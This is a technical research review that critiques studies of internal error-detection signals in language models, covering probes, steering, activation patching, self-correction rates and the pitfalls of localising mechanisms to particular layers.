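The timing of the signal makes this conclusion doubtful. In a sample of 89 traces from Qwen2.5-3B, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.787 on the first reasoning step alone and 0.800 on the full trace. If later steps added much information about actual errors, the probe should have done clearly better on the full trace. The researchers also describe the signal as present before any error appears in the text. Since there is no mistake to detect at that point, the probe must at least partly be predicting failure, perhaps from the difficulty of the problem. The signal may resemble the value axis more than an error detector. The results for Qwen2.5-7B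 fit error detection better, because the gap between wrong and correct traces grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the solution went on.

The text classifier's AUROC of 0.59 also comes from the first step, so the fair comparison is with 0.787, not 0.95. Even this comparison favors the activations, because they contain information about the question, while the classifier's only input was the words of the step.

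To control for difficulty, the researchers sampled five traces per problem and compared wrong with correct traces on the same problem. Wrong traces scored higher in the four ordinary models tested, by 0.55 standard deviations in Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B. If the scores are roughly normal, a difference of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, so most of the 0.95 seems to reflect differences between problems.

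The control failed in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On the 14 problems that the model solved in only some attempts, wrong traces scored slightly lower than correct ones (*d* = −0.30, p = 0.447). With so few problems, this result is also compatible with a moderate effect in the expected direction, but the study provides no good evidence that the signal in a reasoning model reflects errors in the trace rather than the difficulty of the problem.

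### Four attempts to use the signal

All the interventions were on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, neither of which is a reasoning model. The table shows accuracy with and without each intervention. The steering result is the best of the five strengths tested. The baseline for selection is a random choice among the same 12 traces.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering away from the error direction | 0.53 → 0.56 | 0.60 → 0.64 |
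| Selecting the trace with the lowest error score | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.72 → 0.70 |
| Retrying only the answers known to be wrong | 0.60 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.71 |
| Patching in activations from a correct trace | 0.65 → 0.35 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Blending the two traces' activations equally | 0.65 → 0.00 | 0.33 → 0.07 |

Yuan and colleagues argue that the signal detects errors but does not correct them, much as a thermometer shows a fever without curing it. They regard patching as the strongest evidence for this. When they blended activations from correct and wrong traces in equal parts, the model stopped writing coherent solutions. But the traces were separate attempts at the same problem, so their positions did not line up, and the blend was a state that neither trace would produce. The incoherent output is therefore unsurprising, and it does not show whether the error signal has a causal role.

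A more specific patch subtracted only the error direction and raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.33 to 0.47. The paper doesn't state the number of problems, but all the 7B figures in this experiment are consistent with a sample of 15. If that is right, the model went from solving 5 problems to solving 7, which is too small a change to show whether the signal drives correction.

The selection experiment tests how well the probe ranks traces, not whether the model uses the signal. Its results also support the concern that the probe may be tracking problem difficulty. Qwen2.5-3B solved 88% of the problems in at least one of 12 attempts, so there was usually a correct trace to choose. Yet a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 across different problems was barely better than chance at choosing among traces for the same problem, and much worse than a majority vote, which reached 75%.

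The steering formula has a problem of its own:

h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ, which gives h′ · ŵ = (1 − α)(h · ŵ).

Here ŵ is the probe's error direction. At α = 1 the projection becomes zero. At α = 2 it changes sign, so an activation with a projection of 3 moves to −3, as intended, but one at −3 moves to 3, towards error. At α = 8 the second activation would move to 21. High strengths therefore push some activations in the wrong direction, which makes the failure at those strengths hard to interpret. Subtracting a fixed amount would have avoided this.

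More fundamentally, removing an error signal is an odd way to produce corrections. If the signal works like an alarm, turning it off leaves the error in place and might stop the model from responding to it, as in the LessWrong experiment. Yuan and colleagues lowered the signal and counted right answers, but a test of whether it triggers correction should raise it after an error and count how often the model goes back over its work.

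They also conclude that reinforcement learning does not close the gap between detecting errors and fixing them. They base this on the probe's accuracy in the distilled R1 model, where they did not test any intervention. Their results for the two Qwen models do show that this signal is not a convenient way to improve answers. A high AUROC was a poor predictor of an intervention's effect, as it was at the positions in Gemma that encoded the verdict without affecting it.

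### Starting a correction and finding the answer

To repair a mistake, a model has to go back to the faulty step and then find the right answer. A signal could cause the first without helping with the second. Suppose that an intervention makes corrections more frequent. Its effect on accuracy is then approximately

change in accuracy = e · Δd · r − (1 − e) · Δf · b.

In this formula, e is the share of traces with an error that would lead to a wrong answer, Δd is the increase in corrections on those traces, and r is the share of these corrections that succeed. On the other traces, Δf is the increase in unneeded corrections, and b is the share of these that change a right answer to a wrong one.

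Suppose an intervention raises the correction rate by 20 percentage points on traces with errors and by 2 points on the others. If every trace contains a simple inserted error and 70% of corrections succeed, accuracy rises by 1 × 0.20 × 0.70, or 14 points. On an ordinary benchmark, perhaps 5% of traces contain an error and only 10% of corrections succeed, so the gain is 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.1 points. If 5% of the unneeded corrections spoil an answer, the loss is 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.05, which is also about 0.1 points, so the intervention has almost no net effect on accuracy there.

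This resembles the critique-vector results, which were strong on GSM8K-Error and weak on ordinary benchmarks. It also fits the retry experiment, in which Yuan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to revise only its wrong answers. Detection was therefore perfect by design, and no right answer could be made wrong, yet accuracy rose by only 1 percentage point. Since 40% of the answers were wrong, the model corrected about one in 40 of them. The models Tsui tested were similarly bad at catching their own uncorrected errors.

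Lack of ability cannot fully explain the low repair rate. Given three fresh attempts, Qwen2.5-3B solved 73% of the problems at least once, compared with 60% on its first answers. The model could often reach the right answer by starting over but not by revising a wrong solution. Its earlier reasoning may have interfered with the revision, or the request to revise may have been ineffective.

To test the causal claim, one could raise and lower a candidate direction after a reasoning model's own errors and measure how often the model begins a correction. Adding a hand-written "Wait" at each level of the direction, as suggested for the clamping experiment, would show how often corrections succeed once they have begun. A direction that only triggers corrections should change how often they begin, while one that helps with the repair should also change how often they succeed.

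### Inserting doubt into the text

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) separated these two stages using text instead of steering. Four instruction-tuned models with about 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and, after every step, wrote their percentage confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Theron used problems that a model solved in some attempts but not others, and had Claude Opus 5.5 find the first mistake in each wrong solution. Claude picked the exact step in 85 of 100 solutions with known errors.

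The confidence percentages the models stated barely helped identify errors. At the first wrong step, average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.50 is chance. Theron leaves open the possibility that the models represented errors internally without reflecting them in these percentages.

Theron then cut the solutions after the first wrong step, replaced both percentages with 95%, 50% or 10%, and sampled new continuations. Lowering the percentages from 95% to 10% raised the share of correct final answers by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. In another version, the instructions also told the model to re-examine its steps if its rating for the solution fell below 50%. The table shows results for this version, where "going back" means that the continuation contains a phrase such as "wait", "mistake" or "recalculate".

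| Model | Right answers after an error, 95% | Right answers after an error, 10% | Going back after an error, 10% | Going back after a correct step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 38.0% | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% | 32.5% | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9% | 9.4% | 29.5% | 23.7% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% | 38.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |

The difference between starting a correction and completing one is clearest in Llama, which went back in 92.3% of the continuations but reached the right answer in only 32.5%. It also went back almost as often when the step was correct. Evidently, the low percentages controlled whether the models reconsidered, and it made little difference whether the step was actually wrong.

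Theron's results suggest that error detection and repair are both bottlenecks. Theron concludes that detection is the bottleneck, because the models can recover once someone prompts them to doubt their reasoning. But even when Theron added a sentence to identify the step that seemed to contain an error, no model reached the right answer more than 43% of the time on problems it could sometimes solve.

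With the instruction to re-examine, lowering the percentages after correct steps introduced unneeded doubt and reduced Llama's accuracy from 76.2% to 53.4%, a drop of 22.8 points. Lowering them after errors raised accuracy by 15.9 points. An external monitor that inserts doubt would therefore have to be right in more than 22.8 / (22.8 + 15.9), or 59%, of its warnings to improve Llama's results. The threshold was 28% for Qwen and 81% for Mistral. Raising an internal error signal could do similar harm, so steering studies should also report how many correct steps the model abandons.

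These models were not reasoning models, and a written percentage may act through different components than an internal signal does. Some of the right answers also came from sampling a new continuation, because Qwen recovered in 21.4% of cases with its original percentages and no added instruction.

### Failures that another attempt can and cannot fix

The value of r also depends on whether the model could have reached the answer at all from where it went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, measured this in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both in thinking mode. They collected 144,000 traces from each model on hard mathematics problems and divided the traces into steps of at least 400 tokens. From about every second step of each wrong trace, they sampled 8 or 16 new continuations. If V(t) is the share of continuations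 from step t that reach the right answer, the best chance still ahead is

V*(t) = the largest V(t′) for any t′ ≥ t.

They treat a trace as recoverable at step t if V*(t) is above 0.1. A wrong trace is a capability gap if it is unrecoverable from the start, a near miss if it remains recoverable throughout, and a PIT if it is recoverable until a particular step and unrecoverable from then on. Of the 22,877 wrong traces from the 4-billion-parameter model that they used to train one of their probes, about 55% were capability gaps, 39% PITs and 5% near misses. More frequent corrections would do little for the capability gaps.

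A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct reached an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier that used only 11 simple properties of the text, such as the frequency of backtracking phrases, reached 0.78 and 0.77. This gap is much smaller than the one Yuan and colleagues found on the first step, although the two comparisons used different models, problems and amounts of text. Much of the information about failure in a long chain of thought may be visible in the text itself.

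The probe was also much better at recognising some failures than others. Subhnil and colleagues counted a wrong trace as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed 47% of near misses, 81% of PITs and 80% of capability gaps. Using such a probe to decide when to retry would direct many retries to traces where another attempt can help, but near misses are the rarest type of failure.

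A probe that read the same layers but was trained differently gave the opposite ranking. For each wrong trace, its training target was the share of continuations that succeeded, and it scored near misses as more likely to succeed than PITs. A probe's scores therefore depend on its training as well as on what the activations contain, which is a reason for caution when a single probe appears to show what a model "knows" about its errors.

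The researchers also tried to locate the step at which a PIT became unrecoverable. Their baseline was a rule that ignores the activations and always picks a step at a fixed, late fraction of the trace. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the rule came within two steps of the correct one in 46.9% of cases. A probe trained for this task did so in 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of 10 runs. Averaging the predictions of five probes improved accuracy by 2.6 points, but only under one of two training schemes. In the larger model, the one probe they tested also did worse than the rule.

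Their target differs from the first wrong statement because a model can recover from a false calculation, and a correct step can lead it into an approach that it never completes. The experiment also had technical weaknesses, since the labels came from few continuations per step and, in about half the traces, the activation recorded for the final step came from an earlier one. Subhnil and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the probes they tested. Sampling is currently more reliable for finding the target step. Their search through stored continuations came within two steps of it in 80.4% of cases, although they had used the same continuations to define it.

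## Checking whether a reported location holds up

Subhnil and colleagues found that a rule that ignored the activations did just as well as their probes, so the probes had not found the decisive step. Claims about layers and attention heads rarely come with such a baseline, and a patching sweep nearly always produces a peak somewhere. Interpretability researchers have documented several ways a peak can be misleading, mostly on simple tasks such as naming the city a landmark is in. The same problems can affect studies of error signals, where researchers have run few of the necessary checks.

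### The pairs and the outcome can move the peak

Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL on factual sentences, at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the subject with noise, but hardly peaked when they replaced it with a different subject. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was 2 to 5 times as high with noise as with replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper result. Two groups that corrupted the subject differently could easily disagree about whether there was a location to report, even if they studied the same facts in the same model.

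The outcome measure also affected which tokens seemed to matter most. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers and divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing tokens, this ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger total effect on probability, but the middle tokens had the larger total effect on logit difference.

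Which heads patching finds also depends on which words the researcher alters. In the John and Mary task, altering the second "John" and patching single heads revealed at most one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. Altering the two names in the first clause revealed all three with almost every method. Both results are correct, because the two alterations change different information and so patching traces different parts of the computation.

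One can also create an error trace in two ways, by changing a correct 13 to 16 or by keeping the 13 and changing the problem from 5 + 8 to 5 + 9. With the second method, the written answer is the same in both traces but correct in only one. Patching a layer that registers errors should have a strong effect with both kinds of pair, while patching a layer that only carries the digit changed in the answer should have a strong effect only with the first. I would be wary of any location that appears with only one kind of pair or one outcome measure.

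Zhang and Nanda patched only from the uncorrupted run into the corrupted one and suggested comparing this with the opposite direction. The sweep in the LessWrong post used the opposite direction, patching from the error trace into the error-free trace, so Zhang and Nanda's results do not show how much the sweep's peak depends on such choices.

### A direction can work without being used

Patching along a single direction has its own problem. Suppose an MLP's internal activation has two coordinates, (a, b). The activation is (0, 0) in the error-free trace and (4, 0) in the error trace. Later layers ignore a, and the logit of "Wait" rises by the value of b. This MLP plays no part in the correction, and copying its whole activation into the error-free trace correctly has no effect.

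Now patch only along the diagonal, v̂ = (1, 1) / √2. The activations differ by 4 / √2 along this direction, so the patch adds

(4 / √2) × (1, 1) / √2 = (2, 2),

and the logit of "Wait" rises by 2. The patch has converted a difference in a, which has no effect on the output, into a change in b, which never normally varies. Patching along either coordinate alone would do nothing.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda call the first coordinate disconnected and the second dormant. Real MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's internal activation has 3,072 numbers and its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation cannot affect the output. A researcher who trains a direction to have the largest possible effect can therefore easily find a mixture like the diagonal.

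They found such a mixture in the John and Mary task. They trained one direction in an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream after the same layer. Each direction was meant to encode which of the two names came first. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the model no longer preferred either name on average.

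| What was patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed, while the residual-stream direction lost little. Training could find an effective direction even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers. This is strong evidence that successful patching along a trained direction does not establish what an MLP normally does.

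In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part too. A test that removes this part might reject the genuine representation.

Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper to show that the test can reject a direction that carries the signal. The network turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which gives x again. The third coordinate clearly carries the signal, and patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. After the disconnected part of this direction is removed, patching raises the output only to 1.8, so the test would reject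 the third coordinate.

That result depends on how the vector is scaled. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has length less than 1, but the projection formula only works for vectors of length 1. With the vector rescaled to (0, 2, 1) / √5, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should make the loss larger, which seems to be a mistake. The example still doesn't show that the test works. Only one direction affects this network's output, so the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory would also pass the rescaled test.

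The reply's other objections are stronger. The 46.7% effect changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find any relevant structure. The original paper argues that several components usually share a task, and that three components with an effect this large would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that the original paper's second experiment, which was on facts, trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. In their own replication of the name task, a trained direction in the residual stream produced the intended answer in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the MLP. The two groups disagree about what to call the MLP result, but both found the residual stream a more reliable place to look.

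This is reassuring for the layer-20 direction in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which lies in the residual stream. That direction is also a difference in means, so it wasn't trained to have a large effect. In the two-coordinate example, the difference in means is (4, 0), and patching along it has no effect, which is the correct result. For trained directions, patching the whole activation as well is a useful precaution. If patching a direction has a much larger effect than patching the activation that contains it, as in the MLP column, the result needs further explanation.

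### Other components can compensate for an ablation

Removing a component can also give a misleading result, because later components may change what they do in response. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They calculated each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

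For most prompts and layers, removing a layer's output lowered the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect the logit to fall by at least that much, because later layers also lose the input they were getting from that layer. In one example, removing the attention output at layer 18 caused the attention heads at layer 20 to contribute much more than usual, and some later MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less.

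In an invented example, an attention layer contributes 2 to the logit of "Wait". When an experimenter ablates it, a later attention layer contributes 1.2 instead of 0.5, and an MLP that normally subtracts 1 subtracts only 0.5. The logit falls by 2 − 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.8, so the ablation understates the first layer's direct contribution by more than half.

The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so its training never required it to work with missing parts. Later studies of the phenomenon include *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

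Compensation happens in response to an ablation, unlike the redundancy between token positions in Gemma, where several copies of the information exist beforehand. One can detect compensation by comparing the direct contributions of all later components with and without the ablation, and measure the ablated component's own effect by holding the later components at their normal outputs. The ablations also need repeating with different replacement activations. McGrath and colleagues used 15 for each prompt and found that the effect varied substantially between them.

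This could help explain why DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B still eventually accepted a correct solution after Lee and colleagues switched off 351 heads. The remaining heads may have taken over the comparison only because the others were missing. If so, they should contribute much less to it when no heads are switched off.

### Steering can succeed at the wrong layer

Researchers often try to confirm a location by changing the model there and checking that its behaviour changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues consider this test reasonable but incomplete. A successful edit does not show that edits work better where the localisation is stronger, that the chosen component is necessary, or that it is the best one to edit.

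*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes a finding that a common method for rewriting a fact in a model's weights works whether or not the edited layer appears to store that fact. To explain this, Makelov, Lange and Nanda show that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the edit closely resembles an intervention along a single direction of an MLP's activation. Without the disconnected part of this direction, the intervention scores below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is complete success. The edit therefore seems to activate a dormant pathway, which changes the model's answer but provides little evidence of where the original fact was stored.

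The LessWrong post clamped its direction only at layer 20, and clamping at layer 14 or 24 might have worked equally well. To find out, the researcher could compute a direction at every layer, steer with each one and compare the results with the patching curve. Each steering change should be the same fraction of the activation's length at every layer, because activations tend to grow with depth. If steering works about equally well over half the network, its success at layer 20 is not evidence that layer 20 is special.

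### A high circuit score can leave out the failures

Circuits also need checking on prompts that the model gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested several circuits for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, including one that earlier researchers had assembled by hand. They replaced all activations outside each circuit with their averages and compared the circuit's answers with the full model's. The circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

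Because errors are rare, a circuit can score well on the usual measures while missing most of them. The hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956, where 1 means that it matches the full model on average, yet it reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. Both numbers depend on what the researchers put in place of the components left out of the circuit, so a reader can't interpret either without knowing the replacement. These results used average activations. With activations from another prompt, the same circuit's faithfulness fell to 0.644, while its share of reproduced errors rose to 40.6%.

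Part of the gap could arise because the model tends to be nearly undecided when it makes errors, so any small change can switch its answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers for which the model's preference was about equally strong. This narrowed the gap in several multiple-choice tests, but the gap remained for every circuit they tested on the John and Mary task.

They also showed that the errors the hand-built circuit failed to reproduce have identifiable causes. Adding attention heads at selected positions to the circuit raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure raised the share to between 17.3% and 41.3%. Some of the added heads carried information about the object being given, such as the bone in "gave a bone to".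 This information affected which name the model chose, an effect the original circuit did not include.

In their study of addition-checking circuits, Bertolazzi and colleagues left out pairs on which the model gave a wrong verdict. But a good circuit should accept the same repeated errors as the full model and reject the few that the model rejects. An equivalent test for a reasoning model would include errors that the model overlooks and correct steps that it needlessly interrupts.

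### Comparing the reported layers

The table shows the layers that the main studies report, as a percentage of each model's depth. Some studies count layers from 0 and others from 1, which can shift a figure by 3 or 4 percentage points in a model with 28 layers.

| Study | Model (number of layers) | Layer | Share of depth | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *finding an error detection feature in deepseek r1* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (28) | 20 | 71% | patching the residual stream, probably at the last position |
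| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B (62) | 15 / 30 / 35 | 24% / 48% / 56% | restoring the answer token / line break / last prompt token |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B (28) | 10 / 15 / 19 | 36% / 54% / 68% | the same three positions |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B (28) | 12–13 | 43–46% | attention patterns and patching of heads |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, trained on CountDown (36) | 17 | 47% | disabling heads |
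| Ward and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (32) | 10 | 31% | steering before backtracking |
| Phan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B (36) | 21 | 58% | steering with the critique vector |
| Phan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (64) | 44 | 69% | steering with the critique vector |

The figures range from 24% to 71%, but they measure different quantities, so they do not contradict each other. In Gemma alone, the three peaks span about a third of the model's depth because they occur at different token positions. A layer number is therefore hard to interpret without a token position. The steering figures are the least informative about location, for the reasons given above.

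The methods agree most closely at the final position. Qwen 2.5 7B peaks at layer 19, and the distilled model, which has the same number of layers, recovers most of the effect at layer 20. One model was judging an answer and the other was about to continue a chain of thought, so this looks like a replication.

However, the curve at the last position has to rise somewhere, and it may rise at a similar depth for any information the model needs for its next token. In GPT-2 small, on a task that involves no errors, Wu and colleagues found that information about the order of the names appears at the last token mainly in the ninth of 12 layers, or 75% of the way through. A simple control would be to repeat the sweep in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with pairs that differ in something other than an error but still change the next token. If those curves also jump at layer 20, the model probably moves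 information to the output position there, whether or not the information concerns an error.

The heads that compare numbers are at similar depths in the two small Qwen models, between 43% and 47% of the way through the layers. This agreement is more meaningful because both studies identified heads with a specific function, but the models come from the same family and both tasks are simple arithmetic.

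### When probing and patching name different layers

Probing and patching can point to different layers in the same model. Suppose a probe on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B works best at layer 12, or 43% of its depth, while patching points to layer 20. Both results could be correct, because the probe finds where information about the error is easiest to read, while the patch finds where one position holds enough of it to change the logit of "Wait". The two methods could have found different stages of one process, in which the model registers a mismatch at the wrong number by layer 12 and copies that information to the end of the sentence by layer 20.

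The probe and the patching experiment may also have found different things. A probe trained to predict wrong final answers, like the one Yuan and colleagues used on this model, can succeed by recognising difficult problems. Patching between traces of the same problem holds difficulty constant. Chance could also easily decide which layer is best for the probe if the AUROC is between 0.84 and 0.86 at every layer from 8 to 24 and the test set has a few hundred traces.

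A fair comparison of probing and patching would use the same pairs for both and apply each method at every layer and at several positions. If the methods agree, the probe should become accurate at the wrong number by layer 12, but at the last position only around layer 20, where the patching curve rises. Removing the probe's direction at the wrong number at layer 12 should lower the logit of "Wait". Preventing later tokens from attending to the wrong number between layers 12 and 20 should also lower that logit, and make the probe less accurate at the last position.

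The probe might already be accurate at the last position by layer 12, even though patching there has no effect until layer 20. The information would then be present early, but later layers would still need something else from the surrounding text. If removing the probe's direction leaves the logit unchanged, the model may not use the information the probe detects.

### What a new claim should report

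The researcher should choose the layer and direction on one set of problems and measure their effect on another. The sets should be split by problem rather than by pair, because two pairs from the same problem share much of their text. The second set should also include types of error that were absent from the first. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions with new names, objects and sentence templates, and found that overfitting was a concern when the training set contained few names. Picking the best of 28 layers is also a form of fitting, so the final recovery percentage should come from the second set.

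Patches along random directions should change the activation by the same amount as the patch they are compared with. In the earlier example of projection patching, the patch along the error direction had a length of 8, while one along a random direction would typically have a length of only about 0.3. Almost any candidate would look effective beside such a small change. Differences between unrelated error-free traces make a harder and fairer comparison than random vectors, because they lie in directions along which the model's activations vary. More than one draw is needed, because the results of random circuit additions in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* varied widely.

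Researchers should test restoration and ablation at the same layer and position, and specify the replacement activation. If only restoration has an effect, they should check for other copies of the signal and for compensation before concluding that the location is unimportant.

An average recovery of 70% could mean that every pair recovers about 70%, or that 70% of pairs recover completely and the rest not at all. The second case would suggest that the location handles only some errors. A histogram of the individual effects, ideally with the error types marked, would distinguish the two cases. Papers should also report the raw logit changes. One can also resample the pairs many times and find the layer where the effect peaks in each sample. If the peak moves between layers 17 and 22, the claim should be about that range rather than layer 20.

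Finally, the result should hold in a second model. The LessWrong post reports no separate test pairs, random directions or second model, which is understandable for a weekend's work but makes the location it reports provisional. Another distilled Qwen model would be convenient but a weak test, because it would have the same teacher model and probably much of the same earlier training. A reasoning model from another family would be better. The layer number need not match, but the signal should reach the positions in the same order, as it did in Gemma and Qwen.
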